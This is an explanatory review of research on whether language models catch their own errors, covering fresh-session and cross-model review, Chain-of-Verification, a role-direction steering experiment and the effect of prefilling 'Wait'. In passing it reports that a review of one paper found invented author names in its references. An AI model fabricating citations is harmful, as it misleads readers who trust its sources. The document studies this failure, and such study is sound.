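To test the effect of context, *Reasoning Shift* (2026) removed the last 64 tokens from models' reasoning and had them rewrite the ending. With a long text added to the context, 46% of the new endings ended the reasoning, compared with 21% without it. The models also used fewer words associated with checking, such as "wait". Even 128 added tokens had some effect. A long session might cut a review short in the same way, although these models were solving problems rather than reviewing finished work.

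A review in a new session or by another model could be worse if the reviewer doesn't know the purpose of the work. A program that sorts customers by name looks correct unless the reviewer knows that the user wanted them sorted by date.

### A direct test of the advice

In *Cross-Context Review* (March 2026, later revised), Song Tae-Eun compared reviews with and without the production history. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean, split equally among Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude also produced five errors to inject into each artifact, 150 in total. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays. Claude reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions.

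Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of reported problems that match an injected error, and recall is the share of injected errors that the review finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the fresh session, Claude reported an average of 4.5 problems per artifact, of which 1.4 matched one of the five injected errors. Precision was therefore about 31%, recall about 28% and F1 about 29%. Song's figures differ slightly because they are averages of the individual artifacts' scores. The revised results are below, in percentages.

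| Review | What Claude saw | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Artifact only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 37.2, 25.0, 23.7 |
| One same-session review | Full history | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 | 25.7, 28.6, excluded |
| Fresh session with original prompt | Prompt and artifact | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 | 23.8, 20.8, 26.9 |
| Second same-session review | Full history and first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 | 18.7, 22.5, 23.9 |

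The fresh session and the single same-session review each found about 1.4 errors per artifact. The fresh session scored slightly higher because it reported about one fewer finding that didn't match an injected error. Some of the unmatched findings could be real mistakes that Claude made while writing the artifacts, so the precision figures may be too low in every condition.

### What the author withdrew

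The fresh session ranked first in only the first of three runs, and the first version of the paper included significance tests for that run alone. That version nevertheless reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives and ranked first in every run.

Song also found that 92% of the findings recorded for the third run of the single self-review appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output and excluded the run, which raised the self-review's F1 from 24.5% to 27.1%. The fresh session's lead over the self-review was then no longer significant (p = 0.26, compared with 0.043 with the run included). None of the records contain Claude's raw output, so the remaining runs are unverified too.

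The fresh session still beat a second same-session review (p = 0.004), but most of that lead comes from the first run. In the other two runs, the two conditions averaged about 24% and 23%. If the second review left out problems the first had already listed, its score would also understate what the two reviews found together.

Claude wrote its same-session reviews in Korean and its fresh-session reviews in English, which also complicates the comparison. English may have helped Claude reason, but the scoring software compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it could have missed some matches in the English reviews. Song is uncertain whether the language difference helped or hurt the English reviews on balance.

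The same-session condition may also have differed from an ordinary conversation. Song ran all the reviews through a tool that starts each one with an empty context, so the production history presumably had to be supplied as text. If so, the artifact might not have been in the assistant's turn, and the experiment would provide little evidence about the role label.

The comparison between the two fresh-session conditions is cleaner, because both produced English reviews and differed mainly in whether Claude saw the original prompt. Adding the prompt lowered F1 from 28.6% to 23.8% (p = 0.057), so knowing the purpose didn't help and may have hurt. With the prompt, Claude found 9% of the errors that made an artifact unsuitable for its intended environment, compared with 13% without it, although knowing the purpose should matter most for these errors. In the single same-session review, with the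 full history, it found 18%. Song didn't test these differences for significance.

Song also had fresh sessions review the paper itself. One found 15 errors. A later session, asked to check the references, found invented or incorrect author names in 7 of 15 entries. That session had a new task as well as a new context, so its result doesn't show how much the new context helped.

### The same answers with different reviewers

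The reviewer in a new session can also be a different model. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answer 100 olympiad maths problems with numerical answers, and it got 52 right. Three reviewers then each accepted or rejected every answer. When a reviewer rejected an answer, Gemini received the criticism and revised the answer once.

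| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 (85%) | 18 (35%) | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 (56%) | 1 (2%) | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 (4%) | 0 (0%) | 0 | 0 | 52% |

The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b was significant, but the 6-point gain from self-review was not. The two gains did not differ significantly (p = 0.238).

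Gemini reviewed its own solutions in a separate call. Like the other two reviewers, it received only the problem and the last 2,000 characters of the solution. Because all three worked in a fresh context, the experiment compares models rather than sessions, and it can't show whether Gemini would have done better or worse in the original conversation. Gemini still rejected more than a third of its own correct answers, so a fresh context doesn't guarantee good judgment.

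By the formulas in the first section, Gemini had a sensitivity of 1.45 and a criterion of −0.33, while gpt-oss-20b had a sensitivity of 2.23 and a criterion of +0.96. This means gpt-oss-20b was better at telling right answers from wrong ones and much less prone to reject answers. Its sensitivity depends heavily on a single false rejection, and a second would lower it to about 1.9. The two models gave nearly the same number of correct verdicts, 75 and 78.

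Another 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews hit an output limit and counted as acceptances. Tanveer notes that this could only lower the share of wrong answers the model rejected. But it could also have hidden rejections of correct answers, so the model's 2% false rejection rate may be too low.

Self-review did less damage than it could have, because Gemini kept its original answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections. It gave a wrong answer after the other three. If it had changed all 18 right answers to wrong ones, final accuracy would have been 43%, well below the accuracy with no review. The same reviewer could reduce accuracy much more for a model that follows criticism more readily.

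The title attributes the difference to the reviewer's capability, but the reviewers also differed in model family and in how much they wrote. Review by gpt-oss-20b added 2,844 tokens per problem, compared with 1,539 for self-review, even though it led to fewer than half as many revisions. The reviewer may have used those tokens to work out the answers. No condition had gpt-oss-20b solve the problems alone, so the gain might have come from a better solver giving the solution in its criticism.

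### Whether similar models miss the same errors

A larger study supports using a different model family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. The reviewing model received only the problem and the answer, so here too every review took place in a fresh context. They measured the benefit with

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − solver's accuracy

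The estimated improvement from having a solver retry until a reviewer accepts its answer was smallest when models reviewed their own answers, larger when the reviewer was another model from the same family, and largest when it was from a different family. In a subset of 12 models, reviewers were more likely to accept a wrong answer if their own solutions tended to resemble the solver's.

Part of this pattern could come from the formula. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, while one at 40% can gain up to 60. A strong model therefore has little room to improve its own answers and much more room to improve a weaker model's.

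Tie and colleagues suggest that some models gain little from a review because they already check their work while answering, and Lu and colleagues also give evidence for this. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of answers from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in 1% to 2% of answers from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

Applying the formula to Tanveer's results reverses the ranking of the two main reviewers. Of the answers Gemini accepted, 83% were right, 31 points above the initial accuracy. For gpt-oss-20b, 71% were right, a gain of 19 points. Which reviewer is better depends partly on what the system does after a rejection. If it discards rejected answers and generates new ones, a strict reviewer can be useful, since rejecting a right answer mainly means making another attempt. If the solver has to revise its answer in response to criticism,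 a false rejection can lead it to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Checking facts without seeing the draft

A fresh context can leave out even the work under review. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on false factual claims. The model checks its draft by answering questions about it, a method Tie and colleagues also tested. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked where she was born.

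"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" compares several versions of a method in which a model checks its draft by writing and answering questions about it. The tests used Llama 65B, a base model that learned the task from examples in its prompt. In the joint version, the model writes and answers the questions with the draft in view. In the two-step version, it answers them in a separate prompt without the draft. The factored version also gives each question its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another.

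| Version | Lists of people by profession and birthplace, precision | Lists from Wikipedia categories, precision | Biographies, factual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without checking | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | – | – | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks. The role label could have had little effect here, because the model never saw the claim it was checking. But seeing the draft was only part of the problem. On biographies, hiding it added only 2.9 points, while a separate step that compared each new answer with the draft added another 7.7.

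On the first set of lists, the two-step version improved precision by reducing the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced the average number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38.

The form of the question also mattered. On the Wikipedia categories, the factored version had a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions that contained the claim. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with claims in yes-or-no questions whether they were right or wrong. Asking a question that leaves out the claim may therefore work better than putting the claim into a new session.

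This method can't supply facts the model doesn't have. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), Chain-of-Verification without outside tools changed error rates only slightly, from 21.7% to 18.8% on questions about molecules and from 5.8% to 6.0% on questions about crystals.

More recent methods also limit what the checker sees. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, trained one model to play three roles. A solver answers a question from a set of documents, a proposer turns the answer into factual questions, and a checker answers those from the documents without seeing the solver's response. Training penalises any disagreement between the solver and the checker. Averaged over four tests, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's responses consistent with the evidence rose from 55.2% to 75.2%. But they didn't test a checker that could see the response, so their results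 don't show that hiding it caused the gain. The training also doesn't penalise a mistake if the solver and the checker misread a document in the same way.

*Verification Mirage* describes a stricter arrangement for questions about medical images. One stage receives two competing answers without the image and selects what to look for. Another examines the image without the answers. The last stage matches the observation to an answer, with no indication of which one the model originally gave. This hides which answer was the original as well as the reasoning behind it.

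### What developers recommend

Developers of coding agents already build this separation into their products. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, says a fresh context improves code review because "Claude won't be biased toward code it just wrote". It recommends a reviewer that sees only the code changes and the criteria for judging them. The guide gives no measurements to support this. It also warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, so it advises asking only for problems that affect correctness or stated requirements.

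OpenAI's coding agent Codex changes several conditions at once when it reviews code. According to *Review Mode (Core)*, the record of a software change from September 2025, a review starts with an empty history and a special prompt, leaves out the user's standing instructions and can use a different model. The prompt describes the code as the work of "another engineer". The stated reasons are to match the conditions under which OpenAI trained its review models and to keep the review out of the main conversation. An empty history may therefore help because the review models were trained with one, whether or not they would favour their own code.

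Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that the share of proposed code changes at Anthropic that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced a system of several reviewing agents. These figures don't compare reviews in a fresh context with reviews in the original session.

Separate reviewers can still share a solver's mistakes. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for theoretical physics calculations in which reviewers have their own context, instructions and computational tools so that they can derive results independently. The paper acknowledges that a reviewer can still miss a defect that the solver missed.

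### How well the evidence supports a new session

Starting a new session is reasonable advice, but the evidence for it is limited. The best support comes from Khullar and colleagues' code ratings. Song's experiment offers weaker support for using a new session to find errors in finished work. Reviewing in a new session worked better than reviewing twice in the original session, but it had no established advantage over reviewing once in the original session.

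A review in a new session takes few tokens, typically about 5,000 by Song's estimate. It is a sensible default extra check, provided that the reviewer gets any requirements it needs to judge the work. A model from another family may help more, although neither Tanveer nor Lu and colleagues separated the effect of family from differences in ability. For factual claims, asking open questions without showing the draft has better experimental support than pasting the whole draft into a new session.

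A better test of the advice would keep the wording of the review request fixed and change one variable at a time. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) provides one such design, in which a judge sees the same answer with and without the reasoning that produced it. Adding unrelated text would test the effect of length.

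## Why the gap arises and what reduces it

Using a new session or a second reviewer avoids the blind spot but doesn't change the model. Tsui instead tried to make models correct errors in their own turns. He traces the gap to training data that rarely contain corrections. He also found an internal representation of conversational role that affects whether a model uses information it already has.

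### Few corrections in ordinary training data

Chat models learn from example conversations. People who write the answers normally fix any mistakes before submitting their work, so the examples rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. Tsui argues that models get the blind spot from these examples.

As evidence, he counted correction markers such as "Wait", "However", "Hold on" and "Hmm" in public training datasets. In five sets of ordinary instruction data, the largest with over seven million examples, the median example had no markers and 99% had two or fewer. The median was 30 in Mixture-of-Thoughts and 170 in OpenThoughts3, both generated by reasoning models.

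These counts probably exaggerate the difference. Reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, and Tsui counted markers per example, not per thousand words. His list also includes "But" and "However", which often introduce a contrast rather than a correction. s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 examples made for training reasoning, also had a median of zero.

The public datasets are also proxies for the data Meta, Alibaba and other developers used to train the tested models. A general shortage of corrections in training data can't explain why Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B, both without reasoning, differ so much on SCLI5.

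The models' replies show a similar contrast. They contained 179.5% more markers on GSM8K-SC, and 73.6% more on PRM800K-SC, when the error was in the user's turn than when it was in the model's own. But a reply that disputes a user's working is likely to contain words like "However" anyway, so this doesn't show that models fail to correct themselves because the markers are missing. Testing that requires adding corrections to the training data or markers to the text, and Tsui did both.

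### Training on examples of correction

Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with two passes over 5,306 reasoning traces that contained mistakes and their corrections. He used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The blind spot, which had ranged from 83% to 97% on the three datasets, fell by 76.0%. A reduction of that size would leave roughly 20%.

The gain might come from practice at maths or at writing out long working, which the same traces also provide, rather than from the corrections themselves. Either kind of practice could help a model recover from a false step. Telling these explanations apart would require training on the same traces with the corrections removed.

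A larger model shows the same change. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a version of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Tsui gave both models PaLM 2's mistakes on two kinds of puzzle:

| Puzzle | Model | Accuracy, error in user's turn (%) | Accuracy, error in model's turn (%) | Blind spot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects | Llama-3.3-70B | 93.1 | 12.7 | 86 |
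| Tracking objects | Distilled version | 97.3 | 95.0 | 2 |
| Logical deduction | Llama-3.3-70B | 69.4 | 37.1 | 47 |
| Logical deduction | Distilled version | 90.5 | 69.4 | 23 |

On the object puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B could already solve nearly every problem when the error was in the user's turn. Fine-tuning therefore added little ability there, but it led the model to solve the problems when the error was in its own turn too. On logical deduction, the fine-tuned model also got much better at correcting the user's errors, so part of the gain on that task comes from greater ability.

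Fine-tuning also helps when a user asks for a review. Yang and colleagues got their improvement by changing the format of the fine-tuning data, which worked better than ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that either training on a few samples or repeating the question reduced the wavering they had seen after "Are you sure?"

A model can learn to attempt corrections more often without getting better at them. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers at AE Studio pushed models off topic by adding unrelated features to their internal states as the models wrote. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself, but it returned successfully to the question in only 3.8% of trials. Instructing it to stop when it noticed itself drifting raised the share of replies with a fresh attempt from 7.4% to 31.7%. Fine-tuning on examples of self-correction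 also produced more fresh attempts but did not raise the success rate.

This result doesn't contradict Tsui's, because drifting off topic under outside interference is a different problem from getting a sum wrong. But it shows why Tsui was right to score final answers. If he had only counted markers, a model that says "Wait" and then repeats its mistake would have seemed to improve.

### Subtracting the model's own role

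Tsui also looked for the difference between the two conditions inside the model. At every token, each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, its activation, which the next layer takes as input. Tsui recorded the activation at the last token of the error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's. He then averaged the difference over all N items:

d = (1/N) × Σ (activation with error in model's turn − activation with error in user's turn)

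He calls d the conversational-role direction. Because the error's wording is the same in both conditions, most of what is specific to an item should cancel out. From the middle layers onward, the directions from different datasets were more similar than expected by chance, so they seem to reflect something general about the two positions.

To test whether this difference affects correction, Tsui left the error in the model's turn and subtracted a multiple of d from the activation at that one token, in one layer:

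steered activation = activation − strength × d

As controls, he used a random direction of the same length and the reversed role direction. He computed d on GSM8K-SC only and applied it to all three datasets. The figures below are accuracies in percent, with both controls at strength 3.

| Model and dataset | No steering | Role direction, strength 3 | Role direction, strength 5 | Random direction | Reversed direction | Error in user's turn |
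|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SCLI5 | 13.6 | 48.6 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K-SC | 1.9 | 25.8 | 31.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K-SC | 2.0 | 13.4 | 12.3 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SCLI5 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 66.4 | 59.8 | 64.3 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K-SC | 19.0 | 31.4 | 60.8 | 19.1 | 16.3 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PRM800K-SC | 14.1 | 20.5 | 26.6 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 57.6 |

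At a strength of 3, the role direction did significantly better than the random one in five of the six tests. The exception was Qwen on SCLI5, where the reversed direction helped just as much. Qwen's blind spot on those questions was already small.

This is good evidence that the role direction has a causal effect, since steering by the same amount in a random direction had little effect on the maths datasets. It is weaker evidence that role is the main reason these models fail to correct their own errors, because Qwen steered at a strength of 3 got only 31.4% of the GSM8K-SC items right, compared with 89.5% when the error was in the user's turn.

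Subtracting d once (a strength of 1) should move an average activation from its value in the model's turn to its value in the user's. This raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K-SC only from 1.9% to 3.4%, and lowered it on SCLI5 from 13.6% to 9.1%. The model can still detect the role from the rest of the error and the marks around it, so a change at one token may need a strength above 1 to have much effect. A change that large may also produce activations that never occur in normal use.

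Steering too strongly can reduce accuracy. Llama's accuracy on SCLI5 fell from 48.6% to 27.3% when the strength rose from 3 to 5. The controls also became less reliable at 5. The reversed direction should have lowered Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K-SC, but it raised it to 27.6%. Even at 3, Llama's SCLI5 result should be interpreted with caution, because the random direction reduced accuracy to zero. Steering therefore gained 48.6 points over that control but only 35 over no steering.

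It is also uncertain what d represents, because it could partly encode what kind of text comes next. The activation at the last token of the error helps the model predict the next token. After an error, the model's own turn continues with the next step of a solution, while the user's turn continues with more of the user's message or ends.

Separate evidence suggests that models represent the user and assistant roles as opposite directions. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, had a model reflect on 720 conversations from each role's perspective and took the average difference between the activations. Adding this difference at layer 11 of Qwen 3.5 9B raised the score for how closely its messages resembled a real user's from 1.51 to 3.76 on a five-point scale, while subtracting it lowered the score to 1.05. Stronger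 steering overshot here too, and the model began to predict that users would give up on a conversation far too early.

Jeong and colleagues obtained their direction by asking the model to take a perspective, whereas Tsui obtained his by moving a text from one turn to another, so the two directions may differ. Jeong and colleagues also didn't test error correction. Tsui reports steering results for only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether role has the same effect in the other 12 models he tested or in any large model.

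### Adding "Wait"

The simplest remedy needs neither training nor access to activations. Tsui put the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn and let the model continue. Averaged across the 14 models, accuracy rose on all three datasets:

| Text after the error | SCLI5 (%) | GSM8K-SC (%) | PRM800K-SC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |
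| "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Nothing, error in user's turn instead | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |

Tsui reports that "Wait" cut the blind spot by 89.3%. In the table, the remaining blind spot averages −5% on SCLI5, 10% on GSM8K-SC and 19% on PRM800K-SC.

The effect of "Wait" varied widely between models. On PRM800K-SC, Llama-3.3-70B scored 46.0% with "Wait", more than the 35.9% it scored when the error was in the user's turn. Phi-4 rose from 9.2% to 32.8%, less than half of the 71.4% it scored when the error was in the user's turn. "Wait" therefore doesn't simply raise a model's accuracy to the level it reaches on errors in the user's turn.

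A plausible explanation is that text after "Wait" usually contains an objection or a second thought, so the word makes one more likely. Models also produced more correction markers of their own after "Wait", and those with larger increases tended to gain more accuracy.

Yet "Wait" barely moved activations along the role direction. Tsui concludes that "Wait" works through a nearly independent pathway. If so, a model can correct an error without first representing it as a user's, and role can't be the only obstacle. The experiments on drifting off topic also suggest several mechanisms. The researchers found 26 internal features linked to the model's self-interruptions, but switching them all off reduced the rate of fresh attempts by only 25%.

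In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen and colleagues conclude, by contrast, that the word "Wait" is incidental and that the role of the message carrying the claim matters most. The word made no consistent difference in their experiments. The neutral user message produced a larger gain than the one with "Wait" in eight of the 12 pairings of model and task, and the two tied in two others. With GPT-4o, the neutral message raised explicit correction by 50 points and the one with "Wait" by 20.

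The two experiments used "Wait" differently. Chen and colleagues put it in a user message, where the repeated claim already gives the model something to dispute, and found that the word added little. Tsui put it at the start of the model's own next sentence, leaving the role label and the error unchanged, and this closed most of the gap. Chen and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that "Wait" is incidental in the model's own turn.

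Chen and colleagues' stricter scoring also affects their results for prompts that encouraged self-doubt. When they told Qwen2.5-72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors, it rejected the claim in 3.3% of tasks, down from 16.7% with the ordinary request. But it usually recalculated the answer correctly, which Tsui would have counted as a success.

"Wait" is also a hint that something is wrong. The hint is always justified in the benchmark, but in ordinary use a developer would have to add it without knowing whether the answer is right. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and "Wait" fixes about 61 additional errors in every 100, as it did on GSM8K-SC. Accuracy would rise by six points, but the gain would vanish if "Wait" also made 7% of right answers wrong. A model's own errors are probably harder to fix than the injected ones, which would make the gain smaller.

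The method also requires prefilling. If a model doesn't allow this, a user can only put "Wait" in a user message, which is the intervention Chen and colleagues tested.

### Reasoning models and Qwen3's two modes

Reasoning models often write words like "Wait" unprompted. When QwQ-32B corrected an error in the harder maths items, its first word was "Wait" 77% of the time. This is consistent with the small or negative blind spots that Tsui found in reasoning models.

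The July 2025 version of his paper compares six non-reasoning models, the same models with "Wait" added, and their reasoning counterparts. The figures are average percent accuracies on the three datasets, and the error is always in the model's own turn.

| Model without reasoning | No addition | "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.8 | 91.8 | 90.8 (DeepSeek-R1) |
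| phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.4 | 70.7 (phi-4-reasoning-plus) |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.1 | 88.4 | 84.3 (thinking mode) |
| Qwen3-30B | 10.2 | 86.9 | 84.5 (thinking mode) |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.6 | 79.1 | 89.4 (thinking mode) |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.5 | 86.5 | 87.6 (thinking mode) |

Adding one word worked about as well as using the reasoning version in most rows, and slightly better in three. Much of reasoning models' advantage on this benchmark may therefore come from starting to reconsider at all.

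Qwen3-32B recovered from 89.4% of the errors with thinking mode on and from 4.6% with it off. A setting in the chat template switches the mode without changing the weights, so neither missing knowledge nor a lack of corrections in training can explain the difference. The model seems to have learned to correct itself in thinking mode without that behavior carrying over to the other mode.

The number of corrections in a model's training data may therefore matter less than whether they appeared in the format the model is now using. A developer who trains a model to reconsider inside a reasoning block can't assume that it will also do so in a short, direct reply.

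Correction markers aren't essential either. In thinking mode, Qwen3-32B most often began its successful corrections on GSM8K-SC with "The", and Qwen3-14B most often began its successful corrections on PRM800K-SC with "Therefore". The models may have corrected the errors without using a marker, or the markers may have come later in the reply.

Reasoning is a less reliable way to keep models from rating their own outputs too leniently, since Khullar and colleagues found that giving Claude Sonnet 4 more reasoning tokens did not consistently help.

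### Learning to correct through trial and error

Reasoning models usually acquire these habits through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, software scores the final answers, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If pausing to reconsider leads to more right answers, the model learns to do it more often, without anyone having to write examples of correction. Tsui thinks this is how the markers became so common.

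Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to teach self-correction directly. SCoRe, a method from 2024, trained a model over several turns on its own answers, so that it learned from mistakes it had made itself. Recorded corrections may contain different mistakes from the ones the model makes, and a model trained on them can also settle into one way of revising, whatever the mistake.

More recent methods train models to check their answers as well as revise them. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, describe two from 2025. S²R trains a verifier and a corrector in two stages. ReVISE teaches a model to verify its own answers, and its developers identified conditions in which repeated refinement made the output worse.

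Tsui's fine-tuning result may have the weakness that SCoRe addressed. Fine-tuning on recorded traces closed most of the gap in Llama-3.1-8B, but only on injected errors, and a model could learn to correct those and still miss its own errors. Tsui also used only a few thousand traces, far fewer than the large-scale fine-tuning that *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found effective.

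### A mathematical theory that contradicts itself

Petrova and Vejsiu also propose a mathematical explanation of the blind spot. They describe how a small disturbance in a model's internal state grows or shrinks as the model writes, and summarise this with a number r, the spectral radius. They claim the blind spot exists exactly when r is at least 1, so that errors don't fade. They also say a marker such as "Wait" restores correction only if its strength, a number from 0 to 1, exceeds (1 − r)/(1 + r). But this threshold is zero or negative whenever r is at least 1. With r = 1.2 it is about −0.09, so any word that changed the internal state at all would pass, and the theory couldn't explain why "However" works less well than "Wait". With r = 0.5 the threshold is 0.33, but under the theory there is then no blind spot to remove. The proof also contradicts itself, because they calculate that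 the marker's strength must stay below the threshold but conclude that it must exceed it. They report that their predictions came within 3.2% of measured blind spots, but this doesn't fix the problem that every marker meets the condition when r is at least 1.

### Errors that later text is made to fit

An older and simpler idea is that models often stay consistent with what they have already written, even when it is false, which researchers call snowballing. For example, a model that has wrongly said a number isn't prime might go on to invent factors for it.

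In most text, a sentence agrees with the one before it, so a model will probably continue from an error as if it were true, whoever wrote the error. This fits the large blind spots Tsui found on injected errors. It may also explain why a single "Wait" can have such a strong effect, since agreement is less likely to follow that word.

Tsui says the blind spot explains snowballing, but it is a measured difference between two positions and doesn't itself explain what a model writes next. It is at least as plausible that a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has written produces part of the blind spot. The larger gap after a final answer would fit this if firmer commitments are harder to reverse, but the habit of stopping after an answer could also produce that gap.

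Adding text after an error doesn't seem to make the error permanently harder to reject. When Chen and colleagues waited one more turn before relabeling the claim for Llama-3.3-70B, the gain in explicit correction rose slightly, from 87 to 93 points with the memory label and from 60 to 70 points with a neutral user message.

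## Signs of error inside the model before it is asked

Adding "Wait" or training on corrections changes what a model writes. To find out whether the model already has some internal sign that its answer is wrong, researchers have to examine its activations, ideally before anyone asks it to check.

### Reading a signal and testing whether the model uses it

A linear probe turns an activation into a probability. Researchers record activations for many answers, label each answer (as right or wrong, for example) and fit a weight to every number in the activation:

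probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If the probe also works on answers it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the label.

The model may not use that information. A probe that predicts wrong answers could be detecting how hard the question is, and even a real sign of error could be present in the activations without affecting the output. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations, as Tsui did when he steered along the role direction.

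Activation patching tests whether a particular activation can restore a model's output, using three runs. In the first, the model processes a normal input and the software saves its activations. In the second, the model processes a damaged input and its output changes. The third repeats the second, but the software replaces one activation with its saved value from the first. If the original output returns, that activation was enough to restore it. The reverse test, ablation, removes one activation from a normal run to see whether the output changes without it.

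### Sums that models compute but don't check against

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a clear case of unused information in four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models judged short solutions to word problems, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." All four could work out the right sum. Yet Qwen2.5-1.5B judged both solutions correctly in only 12.4% of pairs that combined a faulty solution like this one with its correct version, mostly because it called the faulty one valid. The figure was about 60% when the wrong number appeared only once, so that the equation and the conclusion disagreed.

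The models relied on what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. These are attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, and they respond to whether the digits in the equation match those in the conclusion. Patching six of them was enough to change Qwen's verdicts.

The matching happens in the lower and middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, which is too late for the check. When the researchers added an activation from layer 22 back into layer 1, accuracy on the consistent errors improved by around 81%, so the model could use the sum when it was available early enough.

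Real mistakes may often look like the consistent kind, because models tend to make later text agree with an error. But the study covers only very small models adding two single-digit numbers. Digit matching alone also can't explain the blind spot, since the digits are the same whichever turn they appear in.

### Recall, recognition and two kinds of confidence

Answers to short factual questions have no working to recheck. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and state its confidence. They then prompted it with the same question, its answer after the words "Your answer:" and, on the next line, a request to verify the answer with Y or N. The model then gave a second answer.

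Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its sensitivity was 1.67 and its criterion was +1.34, so it was very reluctant to reject. The paper reports the criterion with a minus sign because it counts endorsements instead of rejections. Gemma then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed, and about a third of these changed answers were right. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, though some of this gain may come from reasoning, which the first prompt forbade but the second answers often contained.

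Kumaran and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from research on human decisions. In a first-order account of confidence, the signal that selects an answer also determines confidence in it. For a language model, that signal would be the probability of the answer's tokens. Gemma always picked the most probable next token, so the signal would favour whatever answer it had just given. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the finished answer and can rate it as wrong.

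They compare this to recall and recognition. Someone trying to recall an actor's name may come up with the wrong one, then recognise that it's wrong when they hear it.

Gemma's stated confidence predicted its later verdict with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for the token probabilities. Among wrong answers, the figures were 0.70 and 0.53. This suggests the confidence rating and the verdict share a source other than the token probabilities.

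It doesn't show that this second source is a better judge, since token probabilities predicted whether the first answer was right slightly better than stated confidence did (0.76 against 0.74). The claim that a first-order system can't detect errors is also too strong, because such a system could flag its best answer whenever that answer had a low probability.

### A verdict formed before the request

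Kumaran and colleagues looked for the second-order signal at the line break directly after the answer. A model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so the activation there can reflect the question and the answer but not the instruction to verify. They trained probes on layer 30 of Gemma's 62 and compared them with a combination of other measures, including token probabilities and stated confidence. The last two columns show AUROCs.

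| What is predicted | Answers included | Other measures combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Gemma will endorse the answer | All | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Whether Gemma will endorse the answer | Wrong answers | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether Gemma will change the answer | Wrong answers | 0.901 | 0.921 |
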